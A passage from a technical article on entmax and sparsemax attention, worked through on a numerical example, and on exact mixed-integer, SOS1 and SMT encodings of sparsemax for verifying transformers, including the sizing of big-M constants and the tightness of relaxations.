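| 3 | 0.383 | 0.102 | −0.164 | −0.25 | yes |

With τ = −0.164, the weights are the squares of 0.764, 0.564 and 0.314, or about (0.584, 0.318, 0.099, 0).

Sparsemax leads to a linear equation for τ, 1.5-entmax to a quadratic one, and 4/3-entmax to a cubic one. Peters and colleagues warn that exact algorithms may not exist for general α.

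### The worked vector across the family

| α | Weights | Relation on the support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | (0.443, 0.297, 0.180, 0.081) | exponential |
| 4/3 | (0.537, 0.314, 0.135, 0.015) | pᵢ = (zᵢ/3 − τ)³ |
| 1.5 | (0.584, 0.318, 0.099, 0) | pᵢ = (zᵢ/2 − τ)² |
| 2 (sparsemax) | (0.700, 0.300, 0, 0) | pᵢ = zᵢ − τ |
| 3 | (0.900, 0.100, 0, 0) | pᵢ² = 2zᵢ − τ |

As α rises, the weights reach zero one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring position. Here the fourth weight reaches zero at α ≈ 1.46 and the third at α ≈ 1.81. The second reaches zero at α = 3.5, where the margin 1/(α − 1) has fallen to 0.4, the gap between the top two scores.

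### The Jacobian

On the support, pᵢ^(α−1) = (α − 1)zᵢ − τ. Differentiating both sides, and using the fact that the changes in the weights must cancel out, gives the Jacobian that Peters and colleagues prove:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_i^2/\sum_m s_m & i = j \\ -s_i s_j/\sum_m s_m & i \ne j \end{cases} \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} p_i^{\,2-\alpha} & p_i > 0 \\ 0 & p_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

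At α = 1, sᵢ is the weight itself and the formula gives the softmax Jacobian. At α = 2, sᵢ is 1 on the support, which gives the sparsemax Jacobian. For any other α, the Jacobian also depends on the sizes of the weights, which Peters and colleagues suggest may give more informative gradients for training. On the worked vector, the slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.25 for softmax, 0.41 for 1.5-entmax and 0.5 for sparsemax.

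For α between 1 and 2, sᵢ shrinks to zero along with pᵢ, so a position enters the support with slope zero and entmax has none of the kinks of sparsemax. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the first derivatives are continuous for α below 2 and the second derivatives for α below 1.5.

### Which members a solver can represent exactly

A piecewise linear map has a constant Jacobian on each of its pieces, and this settles which values of α qualify. Suppose that there are at least three positions. If α-entmax were piecewise linear, one of its pieces would contain an open set of score vectors for which the first three weights are positive. The Jacobian entries in the first row, second and third columns, would be constant there, and so would their ratio:

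$$\frac{\partial p_1/\partial z_2}{\partial p_1/\partial z_3} = \frac{s_2}{s_3} = \left(\frac{p_2}{p_3}\right)^{2-\alpha}$$

But a slight increase in z₂ raises p₂ and lowers p₃, so p₂/p₃ is not constant on any open set. The exponent must therefore be zero, which means α = 2.

With two positions this ratio does not exist, and a second value of α passes. The weights depend on t = z₁ − z₂, and while both are positive, the slope of p₁ is

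$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = \frac{s_1 s_2}{s_1+s_2} = \frac{1}{p_1^{\,\alpha-2} + (1-p_1)^{\alpha-2}}$$

With two positions in the support, the slope of the first weight p₁ with respect to the score difference t is 1/(p₁^r + (1 − p₁)^r), where r = α − 2. The derivative of the denominator with respect to p₁ is r(p₁^(r−1) − (1 − p₁)^(r−1)), which is zero throughout an interval only if r = 0 or r = 1. The slope is therefore constant only at α = 2, where it is 1/2, and at α = 3, where it is 1. At α = 3, p₁ = t + 1/2 for t between −1/2 and 1/2, which is what sparsemax gives for doubled scores. This is of little use for attention, because rows usually have more than two positions, and at α = 3 the weights involve square roots once a third position enters the support.

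For α = 1.5 the formula for τ contains a square root, but a solver does not need the formula. It can treat τ as a variable and impose

$$y_i = \max(z_i/2 - \tau,\, 0), \qquad p_i = y_i^2, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Only one value of τ satisfies these constraints, so they describe 1.5-entmax exactly. Each maximum is a ReLU, which takes one binary variable and the four big-M inequalities. The big-M bounds come from the interval that starts the bisection. The quantity zᵢ/2 − τ is at most 1, and in a box where each score j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, it is at least (lᵢ − maxⱼ uⱼ)/2 + 1/√K. The resulting problem is an MIQCP.

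The squares are still harder for a solver to handle than sparsemax's linear pieces. Once the binary variables are fixed, sparsemax has only linear relations between scores and weights, but pᵢ = yᵢ² remains curved. A typical solver bounds the parabola with tangents below and a chord above, then splits the range of yᵢ to tighten the bounds. On an interval of width w, the chord lies up to w²/4 above the parabola, which is 0.25 on [0, 1] and about 0.0002 after five halvings. The gap never reaches zero, so the solver stops at a tolerance. In theory, the squares still have an advantage over softmax's exponentials, because Tarski's decidability result covers polynomial constraints.

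Verifying a sparsemax transformer is already an MIQCP because of the products elsewhere in attention, so 1.5-entmax makes the problem larger without changing its class. The encoder with 960 rows of 20 scores would need 19,200 more quadratic equations. Liao and colleagues' encoding of sparsemax also contains products, but each is the product of a score and a binary variable, which linear constraints can express exactly when the score is bounded. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), on explanations of transformer circuits that a solver can check, uses sparsemax because it is piecewise linear and mentions entmax only as a related family.

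Other values of α give polynomials of higher degree. For α = 1 + 1/n, the weight is pᵢ = yᵢⁿ, where yᵢ = max(zᵢ/n − τ, 0). *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) identifies these maps with classical smoothing kernels, which weight data points by their distance from a query. When queries and keys have length 1, n = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the Epanechnikov, biweight and triweight kernels. These all reach zero at a finite distance, unlike the Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to softmax. Softmax is the limit as n grows, because setting τ = λ/n − 1 turns the weight into (1 + (zᵢ − λ)/n)ⁿ, which tends to the exponential of zᵢ − λ.

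A quadratic solver can handle these powers through intermediate variables. The cube needs two products for each position (y·y, then y²·y), and y¹⁶ needs four. If α − 1 is a fraction a/b, the constraint is pᵢᵃ = yᵢᵇ. If α is irrational, no finite set of polynomial constraints describes the curve relating pᵢ to yᵢ.

In entmax, the threshold must be the value that makes the weights sum to 1. Santos and colleagues also propose r-ReLUmax, a map that places the cut-off a fixed distance below the highest score and then divides by the total. Even with r = 1 its weights are ratios, so it is not piecewise linear. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) learns a separate Tsallis index for each edge of a graph and likewise sets the threshold from the highest score in the neighbourhood. According to an appendix, an earlier version wrongly claimed to recover sparsemax at index 2.

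### A learned α for each head

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, let training choose α. Their translation model has six layers with eight heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (encoder self-attention), within the output so far (decoder self-attention), and from the output to the source (context attention). That makes 144 heads. Each has one extra parameter a, from which the model computes

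$$\alpha = 1 + \text{sigmoid}(a)$$

so α always lies strictly between 1 and 2. Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of the weights with respect to α. No formula gives τ for general α, so Correia and colleagues differentiate the condition that the weights sum to 1. For a position in the support and α > 1, the result is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{p_i\,\bigl(1 - (\alpha-1)\ln p_i\bigr) - w_i\,\bigl(1 + (\alpha-1)H\bigr)}{(\alpha-1)^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_m s_m}, \qquad H = -\sum_{m \in S} p_m \ln p_m$$

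and zero elsewhere. On the worked vector at α = 1.5 the derivative is about (0.257, 0.003, −0.261, 0). Raising α by 0.01 thus moves about 0.0026 of weight from the third position to the first and leaves the second almost unchanged.

Most of the heads that Correia and colleagues tracked moved towards softmax at first, but some reversed after about a thousand steps. One encoder head's α fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2. At the end of training on English–German translation, the encoder's self-attention heads formed two groups, one with α near 2 and the other with α between 1 (softmax) and 1.5, while the decoder self-attention and context attention heads each formed a single group. One head, with α = 1.91, attended mostly to the previous word, and another, with α = 1.05, detected question marks.

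None of these heads is exactly sparsemax, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. A computer stores α as a fraction, so polynomial constraints exist for every stored value. But in 32-bit arithmetic the denominator can be as large as 2²³, about 8.4 million, and a numerical solver can't use equations between powers that high. The practical remedy is to round each α after training to a value with a low-degree encoding. Rounding the head at 1.91 to 2 changes its output on the worked vector only slightly, from about (0.687, 0.313, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The head at 1.05 is harder, because keeping 1.05, which is 1 + 1/20, would need the twentieth power, while rounding to 1.5 would make the head much sparser. Rounding also changes the network, so its accuracy needs measuring again, and a proof covers only the rounded version.

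### The gap between softmax and sparsemax

Requiring attention weights to be piecewise linear can make them differ greatly from softmax weights. For example, given K scores (1, 0, …, 0), softmax assigns the first position a weight of e/(e + K − 1), while sparsemax assigns it a weight of 1 because the gap between the top two scores equals the one-hot margin.

| Number of positions K | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
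|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 1 |

With two positions, softmax and sparsemax weights differ by at most 0.27, which happens when the scores are 1 apart. With more positions, the difference can approach 1. Softmax compares the exponential of the top score with the sum of the exponentials of all the others, so a hundred low scores can together outweigh one high score. Under sparsemax, positions that score at least 1 below the top have no effect, however many there are.

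Softmax and sparsemax also differ when the gaps between scores are small. When all K scores are equal, both give each position a weight of 1/K. If one score then rises slightly, its weight grows at a rate of 1 − 1/K under sparsemax but K times more slowly under softmax. With 100 positions and one score 0.1 above the rest, the weight on that position is 0.011 under softmax and 0.109 under sparsemax.

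### What rescaling can repair

Multiplying the scores by a constant c below 1 before applying sparsemax gives softer weights. For the scores (1, 0, …, 0) with K = 10, c ≈ 0.147 reproduces the softmax weights exactly. But if the first score rises from 1 to 5, softmax gives it a weight of 0.94 and the rescaled sparsemax gives it 0.76. With K = 100, the matching constant falls to about 0.017, and a first score of 5 gets 0.60 from softmax and 0.09 from the rescaled sparsemax. A constant can match softmax at one score gap and one length, but the weights still change differently as the gap grows.

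No choice of c makes rescaled sparsemax match softmax. The difference between two scores determines the ratio of their weights under softmax, whereas under rescaled sparsemax it determines the difference between their weights when both are positive. A small enough c keeps every weight positive over a bounded score box, but it also removes every change of slope, so sparsemax becomes a single affine function on that box, pᵢ = 1/K + c(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the mean score.

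A model trained with sparsemax from the start doesn't need c as a separate setting because, as Correia and colleagues note, the learned matrices that produce the scores can rescale them to make attention sparser or denser. The constant matters more when someone changes the map in a trained model. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), for example, puts entmax into the final layers of a frozen vision–language model without retraining. This changes the attention weights on purpose, to cut off the long tail of small ones.

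Learned matrices cannot fully compensate for varying length, because the same matrices are used for short and long inputs. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that if scores are bounded, softmax under any fixed rescaling approaches uniform weights as the input grows, as measured by entropy relative to its maximum. Entmax with α > 1 can keep its weights unchanged when the added tokens have low enough scores. However, if the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as the square root of log n, so entmax at a fixed scale becomes too sparse on long inputs.

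One remedy keeps α at 1.5 and multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ. In a test that required matching queries to stored key–value pairs, models trained on 64 tokens were tested on about 65,000. Accuracy was 95.3% with this scaling, 9.3% with 1.5-entmax at a fixed scale and 3.0% with softmax.

That scaling brings back the difficulty that entmax removes for exact verification. The model computes β and γ for each query from the query token's vector, using a softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and a hyperbolic tangent, both of which contain exponentials. An exact encoding would need a scale that depends only on the head and the input length. For a fixed length, that scale is a constant, so the scores remain as easy to encode as before.

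## Writing sparsemax as mixed-integer constraints

A solver encoding of sparsemax can use any constraints that only the correct weights satisfy. The optimality conditions of the projection provide such constraints and lead to an encoding with one binary variable per position. The usual algorithm for sparsemax instead sorts the scores, finds the support and then computes the threshold. Liao and colleagues translated this algorithm line by line, which takes K² + K binaries for a row of K scores.

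### The threshold as a free variable

Suppose that each score zᵢ lies between known bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Let the weights pᵢ and the threshold τ be continuous variables, and give each position a slack variable sᵢ and a binary variable bᵢ. The slack is the multiplier μᵢ from the derivation of sparsemax, and has nothing to do with the sᵢ in the entmax Jacobian. The constraints are

$$p_i - s_i = z_i - \tau, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad s_i \ge 0$$

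$$p_i \le b_i, \qquad s_i \le M_i(1-b_i), \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where Mᵢ is a constant at least as large as sᵢ ever needs to be. The first line says that the score's distance from the threshold splits into a part above it, pᵢ, and a part below it, sᵢ. The second line prevents both parts from being positive at once.

For every z in the score box, these constraints have exactly one solution (p, τ). In any solution, if bᵢ = 1, then sᵢ = 0 and pᵢ = zᵢ − τ, so zᵢ ≥ τ because pᵢ ≥ 0. If bᵢ = 0, then pᵢ = 0 and sᵢ = τ − zᵢ, so zᵢ ≤ τ because sᵢ ≥ 0. In both cases, pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0). The weights sum to 1, and only one threshold makes these maxima sum to 1, so τ must be the sparsemax threshold and p the sparsemax weights. These values satisfy the constraints when sᵢ = max(τ − zᵢ, 0) and bᵢ is 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere, so a solution always exists.

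*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) computes the same threshold by minimising the convex function τ + ½ Σ max(zᵢ − τ, 0)² over τ. Its derivative is zero exactly where the weights sum to 1.

When a score exactly equals the threshold, pᵢ and sᵢ are both zero, so bᵢ can be either 0 or 1. The choice does not affect the weights or the threshold.

Replacing sᵢ by pᵢ − (zᵢ − τ) turns sᵢ ≥ 0 into pᵢ ≥ zᵢ − τ, and sᵢ ≤ Mᵢ(1 − bᵢ) into pᵢ ≤ zᵢ − τ + Mᵢ(1 − bᵢ). These are the big-M constraints that Tjeng and colleagues use for a ReLU, with input zᵢ − τ, lower bound −Mᵢ and upper bound 1. A verifier can therefore encode a sparsemax row as K ReLUs that share an unknown offset τ, plus one equation that determines τ.

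An encoding whose only discrete elements are binary variables needs at least K of them if K is at least 2 and the score box reaches every region of sparsemax. Once the binaries are fixed, the remaining solutions form a convex set, so sparsemax must be affine on the scores in that set. Each of the 2^K − 1 supports has a different affine formula on a region with positive volume, so each needs at least one assignment of the binaries to itself. K − 1 binaries have only 2^(K−1) assignments, which is fewer than 2^K − 1.

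### Published relatives of this encoding

The closest published statement appears to be in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), a paper on computing how much a bidder could gain by lying to an auction run by a neural network. The paper replaces the softmax that divided each item among the bidders with sparsemax. It then adds the optimality conditions for sparsemax to the solver's constraints, with the threshold as a variable and without any sorting. The solver's allocations, payments and utilities matched the network's to within about 10⁻⁶.

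Unlike the encoding above, the one from Curry and colleagues also requires that no weight exceed 1, and gives this condition its own multiplier. The condition is redundant because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Including it doubles the number of "one of these two must be zero" conditions from K to 2K and leaves the threshold undetermined for some inputs. For scores (3, 0), any threshold from 0 to 2 satisfies their conditions. The weights are (1, 0) for all of these thresholds, so the encoding is still correct.

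The other difference is that they use no binaries of their own. They declare each pair to be a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), a set of variables of which at most one may be non-zero, and the solver enforces this condition. According to *BilevelJuMP.jl* (2022), Cbc, CPLEX, Gurobi, SCIP and Xpress all accept such sets. *Sparse Convex Optimization Toolkit* (2022) explains that a solver may convert the set to big-M constraints if it can find strong bounds, and otherwise branches on which variable is zero. The advantage is that the user does not have to choose M. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), which deals with the same kind of condition in control problems, calls that choice "no simple task" in general, but it is simple for sparsemax, as the section on big-M constants below shows.

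Yıldırım and Gondzio (2018), in *Global Solutions of Nonconvex Standard Quadratic Programs via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use the same binaries and the same two constraints for the more general problem of minimising any quadratic form xᵀQx over the simplex. Their problem can have many points that satisfy the optimality conditions without being optimal, so they also minimise the multiplier λ, which equals the objective at every point satisfying those conditions. Sparsemax has a strictly convex objective, so only one point satisfies its optimality conditions, and the solver's objective can be used for the verification question instead. On larger instances, their formulations were often orders of magnitude faster than other global methods. This is encouraging for the binary form, but Q was fixed in those problems, whereas a transformer's scores are variables that depend on the input.

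It is also possible to do without binaries. *Dynamic Congestion Pricing in Distribution Networks via a Convex-Analytic Bilevel Reformulation* (2026) attributes the big-M treatment of these conditions to Fortuny-Amat, and avoids it by requiring that one number, the gap from optimality, be zero. For sparsemax the single equation

$$\sum_i p_i s_i = 0$$

has the same effect, because a sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is. It removes K binaries and every M. But it is a non-convex quadratic constraint, and solvers satisfy those only up to a tolerance. If the sum is δ instead of 0, the computed weights can differ from the true ones by a Euclidean distance of √δ. For scores (1, 0) the true weights are (1, 0), yet weights of (0.9993, 0.0007) with τ = 0.0007 violate the equation by only about 10⁻⁶. An error of one part in a million in the constraint becomes an error of seven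 parts in ten thousand in the weights.

### Encoding the sorting algorithm

Liao and colleagues start from the algorithm in Martins and Astudillo's paper. Sorting comes first. They introduce a K-by-K matrix Π of binaries with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, which makes it a permutation matrix, and require

$$\sum_i \Pi_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = 1, \qquad \hat z = \Pi z, \qquad \hat z_1 \ge \hat z_2 \ge \dots \ge \hat z_K$$

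Only permutations that put the scores in descending order satisfy all these conditions. Linear constraints can express the products of binary variables and bounded scores in Πz, so the sorting step by itself doesn't need quadratic constraints.

The next step finds the support. The algorithm's test for the k-th sorted score is whether

$$\rho_k = 1 + k \hat z_k - \sum_{j \le k} \hat z_j$$

is positive. A second vector of K binaries, ζ, records the results through two big-M constraints with a small constant η, for which Liao and colleagues suggest 10⁻⁶:

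$$\rho_k \le M_k^+ \, \zeta_k, \qquad -\rho_k + \eta \le M_k^- (1 - \zeta_k)$$

The first constraint forces ρₖ ≤ 0 when ζₖ = 0, and the second forces ρₖ ≥ η when ζₖ = 1. For the example vector (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5), ρ = (1, 0.6, −0.4, −2.8), so ζ = (1, 1, 0, 0).

Two lemmas supply the constants. The first is that M⁺ can be 1 for every k. Writing ρₖ as 1 plus the sum of the differences ẑₖ − ẑⱼ for j ≤ k makes this clear, because sorting leaves none of those differences positive. The second lemma bounds ρₖ from below. No difference can be more negative than the smallest lower bound minus the largest upper bound, l_min − u_max, and k − 1 of the differences can be non-zero, so

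$$\rho_k \ge \lambda_k = 1 + (k-1)(l_{\min} - u_{\max})$$

If λₖ is zero or negative, M⁻ = |λₖ| + η is large enough. If λₖ is positive, ρₖ is always positive, so the first constraint alone forces ζₖ = 1 and the second is unnecessary.

This M⁻ is the smallest possible value, as the lemma claims, only if just the overall range of the scores is known. Suppose the scores lie within 0.6 of the worked vector. The overall range then runs from −1.1 to 1.8, and λ₄ = 1 − 3 × 2.9 = −7.7. With separate bounds for each position, ρ₄ can go no lower than −6.4, which it reaches at the scores (1.8, 1.4, 0.9, −1.1).

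The number of positions in the support is the sum of the ζₖ, and the last step divides by it. Liao and colleagues avoid the division with a quadratic constraint, in effect

$$\tau \sum_k \zeta_k = \sum_k \zeta_k \hat z_k - 1$$

For the worked vector, this equation becomes 2τ = 2.0 − 1. Linear constraints could also replace the equation, because each product again involves a binary variable.

The algorithm ends by computing pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0), which takes K ReLUs. The compact encoding consists of these ReLUs and the constraint that the weights sum to 1. It needs no sorting, support indicators or division, because the algorithm uses those only to compute the threshold τ, which the sum constraint already determines.

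### The slice that η removes

The algorithm counts a position as supported only if ρₖ > 0, but solvers do not accept strict inequalities. The constraints therefore use ρₖ ≥ η for a constant η. As a result, no value of ζₖ is feasible when ρₖ lies strictly between 0 and η.

For two scores (t, 0) with t positive, ρ₂ = 1 − t. Setting ζ₂ = 0 requires t ≥ 1, and setting ζ₂ = 1 requires t ≤ 0.999999. A perturbed input that produces t = 0.9999995 satisfies neither condition, so the constraints have no solution there, although the network still processes the input normally. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, that result does not cover inputs in this gap. The gap is about as narrow as solver tolerances usually are, so it is unlikely to change a verdict, but the encoding as printed is not quite exact.

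Setting η to 0 closes the gap without making the weights ambiguous. Both values of ζₖ become feasible at ρₖ = 0, but they give the same threshold because neighbouring sparsemax formulas agree on their shared boundary. In the example, t = 1 gives a threshold of (1 − 1)/1 = 0 with one supported position and (1 + 0 − 1)/2 = 0 with two. The algorithm uses a strict test to make the support unique, but an encoding only needs the weights to be unique. For the same reason, the encoding with a free threshold does not need η.

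### Counting the binaries

The sorting encoding uses K² binaries for the permutation and K for the support, which is K + 1 times as many as the compact encoding uses. This count excludes the K binaries (or built-in maximum constraints) that the sorting encoding's final ReLUs add.

| Attention | Rows × scores per row | Sorting encoding | Free threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 1 × 10 | 110 | 10 |
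| Ten positions, two heads | 20 × 10 | 2,200 | 200 |
| Six layers of eight heads, 20 tokens | 960 × 20 | 403,200 | 19,200 |

The middle line has the dimensions of the one-layer network that Liao and colleagues verified. They report roughly 2,500 binary variables for the whole problem, and the 2,200 would account for most of them.

The encodings differ more in the cases their binaries distinguish than in the number of binaries. Ten scores have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and each ordering is compatible with ten support sizes, so the sorting encoding divides the score space into as many as 36,288,000 pieces, while sparsemax itself has only 1,023. Most of the extra pieces separate inputs that share the same affine formula, such as inputs that differ only in the order of two positions outside the support. A solver that branches on the permutation can therefore spend time on distinctions that do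 not affect any weight.

How much time sorting adds is an open question, because the experiments of Liao and colleagues did not include an encoding without it. Solvers remove some redundant binaries before they start, and they can exploit the structure of a permutation matrix. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes their approach as exact but less scalable than others, without separating the computation due to sorting from that due to attention's own products.

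### The smallest valid big-M constants

The constant Mᵢ must be at least the largest slack that position i can have anywhere in the score box. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a method for exploring energy system designs, notes that such big-M bounds need to hold only at points that satisfy the optimality conditions. Sparsemax has one such point for each score vector, so Mᵢ only needs to cover max(τ − zᵢ, 0), where τ is the true threshold.

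The threshold is a maximum of affine functions, one for each non-empty set T of positions, and each has slope 1/|T| or 0 in any given score. Raising one score by δ therefore raises τ by something between 0 and δ. It follows that τ − zᵢ cannot rise when zᵢ rises, and cannot fall when any other score rises. Its largest value occurs at the corner of the box where zᵢ is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds:

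$$M_i = \max\bigl(\tau(u_1, \dots, l_i, \dots, u_K) - l_i,\; 0\bigr)$$

Since this corner belongs to the box, any smaller constant would cut off a valid solution, so the formula gives the tightest constant for a score box. In a network, the scores in a row share a query, so the corner may be unreachable. A smaller constant would then suffice, but finding it requires solving another optimisation problem.

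If position i has zero weight at that corner, it does not affect the threshold, so Mᵢ can be computed as the threshold of the other K − 1 upper bounds minus lᵢ. If this difference is negative, position i is in the support throughout the box.

By the same argument, the largest possible weight p̄ᵢ occurs where zᵢ is at its upper bound and the others are at their lower bounds. The constraint pᵢ ≤ bᵢ can then become pᵢ ≤ p̄ᵢ bᵢ. Liao and colleagues use these corners to bound the weights, and note that they work for softmax too. For a box that reaches 0.6 in each direction from the worked vector, the constants are:

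| Position | Scores allowed | Corner for Mᵢ | Mᵢ | Corner for p̄ᵢ | p̄ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 1.8 | (0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.05 | (1.8, 0.2, −0.3, −1.1) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | (1.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.65 | (0.6, 1.4, −0.3, −1.1) | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | (1.8, 1.4, −0.3, 0.1) | 1.40 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.9, −1.1) | 0.65 |
| 4 | −1.1 to 0.1 | (1.8, 1.4, 0.9, −1.1) | 2.20 | (0.6, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.13 |

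A careless choice would be to use the full range of the scores, 2.9, for every position. Computing the table takes two sparsemax evaluations per position, which is negligible next to the solver's work. When either constant is zero, the position needs no binary variable.

Small values of M matter for accuracy as well as speed. Solvers treat a binary as integral if it is within some tolerance of 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and M = 1,000,000, a binary that counts as 1 still lets the slack reach 10, so the constraint no longer keeps the slack near zero. With M = 2.2, the slack can reach only 0.000022 at the same tolerance.

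### What a fractional binary allows

Before the solver branches, bᵢ can be a fraction, and the constraints pᵢ ≤ p̄ᵢbᵢ and sᵢ ≤ Mᵢ(1 − bᵢ) leave room for it whenever

$$\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i} + \frac{s_i}{M_i} \le 1$$

A position can now lie partly above the threshold and partly below it. Let hᵢ = zᵢ − τ. The weight can then take any value between max(hᵢ, 0) and the line from (−Mᵢ, 0) to (p̄ᵢ, p̄ᵢ), where the first coordinate is hᵢ and the second is the weight. These bounds form a triangle whose height at hᵢ = 0 is p̄ᵢMᵢ/(p̄ᵢ + Mᵢ).

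Position 4 shows why each side should have its own constant. With p̄₄ = 0.13 and M₄ = 2.2 the height is 0.13, compared with 0.69 under the plain constraint p₄ ≤ b₄. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes ReLU encodings that use the larger constant on both sides, and calls the result only slightly worse. Here that would give a height of 1.1, which doesn't restrict a weight because weights are at most 1.

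All positions share one threshold τ, and every relaxed solution has pᵢ ≥ max(zᵢ − τ, 0) with weights that sum to 1, so τ can't be lower than the true threshold. It can be higher, and the leftover weight then goes to positions that should have less or none. For the worked vector, where the true threshold is 0.5, the relaxation with the constants in the table allows any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.87. It also allows weights of about (0.54, 0.14, 0.33, 0) with τ = 0.66 and b₃ = 0.51, although the true weight of position 3 is 0.

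| Constraints on each position | Largest p₃ in the relaxation |
|---|---|
| Exact sparsemax | 0 |
| Mᵢ and p̄ᵢ from the table | 0.33 |
| Mᵢ from the table, pᵢ ≤ bᵢ | 0.41 |
| M = 10, pᵢ ≤ bᵢ | 0.84 |
| No link between pᵢ and sᵢ | 1 |

A solver that handles the pairs as SOS1 sets can start from the last line and branch without deriving any bounds. Branching on b₃ repairs the relaxation in both cases. Setting b₃ to 0 removes the false weight, and setting it to 1 forces z₃ ≥ τ, which the vector in the worked example cannot satisfy.

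### Stronger formulations

Some of the looseness is unavoidable. Any convex relaxation must include the correct weights at every score vector in the box, so it also includes averages of these score-weight pairs. Position 3 has weight 0.65 at the scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.9, −1.1) and weight 0 at the opposite corner, (1.8, 1.4, −0.3, 0.1). The worked vector is the midpoint of these two corners, so every convex relaxation over this box allows p₃ = 0.325 there. The big-M relaxation allows 0.328, so a tighter convex relaxation could lower this value by at most about 0.003.

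The tightest convex relaxation is exact at the corners of the box, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. The big-M constraints, however, depend on the scores only through zᵢ − τ, so they allow the same weights at (1.8, 1.4, 0.9, 0.1), where each score is 0.6 higher than in the worked vector. They still permit p₃ = 0.33 there, although the correct value is still 0.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* calls a formulation sharp if its relaxation, in the original variables, is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the function. It calls the formulation ideal if, in addition, the binaries take integer values at every corner of the relaxation. The big-M encoding of one ReLU is ideal when its input is a single bounded variable, but not when the input is a combination of several variables. The encoding of each sparsemax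 position is therefore ideal with respect to zᵢ − τ, but not with respect to the scores, since τ depends on all of them.

One way to obtain an ideal formulation is to give every affine piece its own copy of the inputs. For sparsemax, each support S gets a binary β_S and a copy of the score vector. The copy for S satisfies the inequalities of that support's region, scaled by β_S, and the copies sum to z. This multiple-choice formulation has the tightest relaxation available for a single row, but with ten positions it requires 1,023 binaries and 10,230 copied scores. The same paper reports a folklore observation that such formulations often perform worse than expected in practice, even for a ReLU, which has only two pieces.

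The paper contributes an ideal formulation of the ReLU with one binary variable and no copies. It has exponentially many inequalities, but the solver adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates, which a routine finds in time linear in the number of inputs. On ReLU image classifiers, this cut Gurobi's solve times by orders of magnitude. The paper's general results cover the maximum of d affine functions over a box, for any d. The sparsemax threshold is such a maximum with d = 2^K − 1, so applying these results directly would work only for short rows.

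Individual inequalities of this kind are easy to derive by hand. In the example box, the threshold is at least (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 1)/3. If position 3 has positive weight, that weight is z₃ − τ, which is at most (1 + 2z₃ − z₁ − z₂)/3 and, since z₃ ≤ 0.9, at most (2.8 − z₁ − z₂)/3. If its weight is zero, any non-negative bound holds. The upper bounds on z₁ and z₂ add up to 3.2, so both cases satisfy

$$p_3 \le \frac{3.2 - z_1 - z_2}{3}$$

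At the corner (1.8, 1.4, 0.9, 0.1), the right-hand side is 0, which removes the false weight without any branching. At the worked vector it is 0.4, which is too weak to help. Adding many such inequalities slows each linear program, so they speed up the solver only if they prune enough of the search. Tests on ReLU networks suggest that they can, but attention scores come from products of variables, and the slack from relaxing those products may outweigh any speedup from the sparsemax inequalities.

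Yıldırım and Gondzio's extra inequalities do not help here. They come from pairs of positions where the objective is not strictly convex along the simplex edge joining them, since two such positions need not appear together in the support of an optimal solution. The sparsemax objective is strictly convex along every edge, so there are no such pairs.

### The SMT form

An SMT solver accepts "or" directly, so the binaries and the constants disappear:

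$$\sum_i p_i = 1 \;\;\wedge\;\; \bigwedge_i \Bigl[\, (z_i \ge \tau \,\wedge\, p_i = z_i - \tau) \;\vee\; (z_i \le \tau \,\wedge\, p_i = 0) \,\Bigr]$$

The two options for each position are the cases bᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, and the uniqueness proof applies unchanged. The formula has K disjunctions, and its size grows linearly with K. A single disjunction with one branch for each support would also be correct, but it would need 1,023 branches for ten positions.

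This form holds for all real scores, while the mixed-integer version needs a bounded box, as the ReLU encoding does. However, this form gives the solver no relaxation to start from. Computing bounds on the scores still helps, because they let the solver discard one option at some positions before searching.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* lists thresholding and finite disjunctions over linear regions among the operations that linear real arithmetic expresses readily, but it does not give a formula for sparsemax. Linear real arithmetic also permits exact rational computation, so the result does not depend on η or an integrality tolerance. For small K, a solver can also check the encoding itself. Two copies of the formula with the same scores z should have no solution in which the two weight vectors differ in some position.

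## The products and normalisation layers that remain in attention

Sparsemax is piecewise linear in the attention scores, but that doesn't make a transformer piecewise linear in its input. The network multiplies queries by keys to get the scores, then multiplies the attention weights that sparsemax produces by values. Both factors in each product can vary with the input. A product of two varying quantities is called a bilinear term, and its graph is curved.

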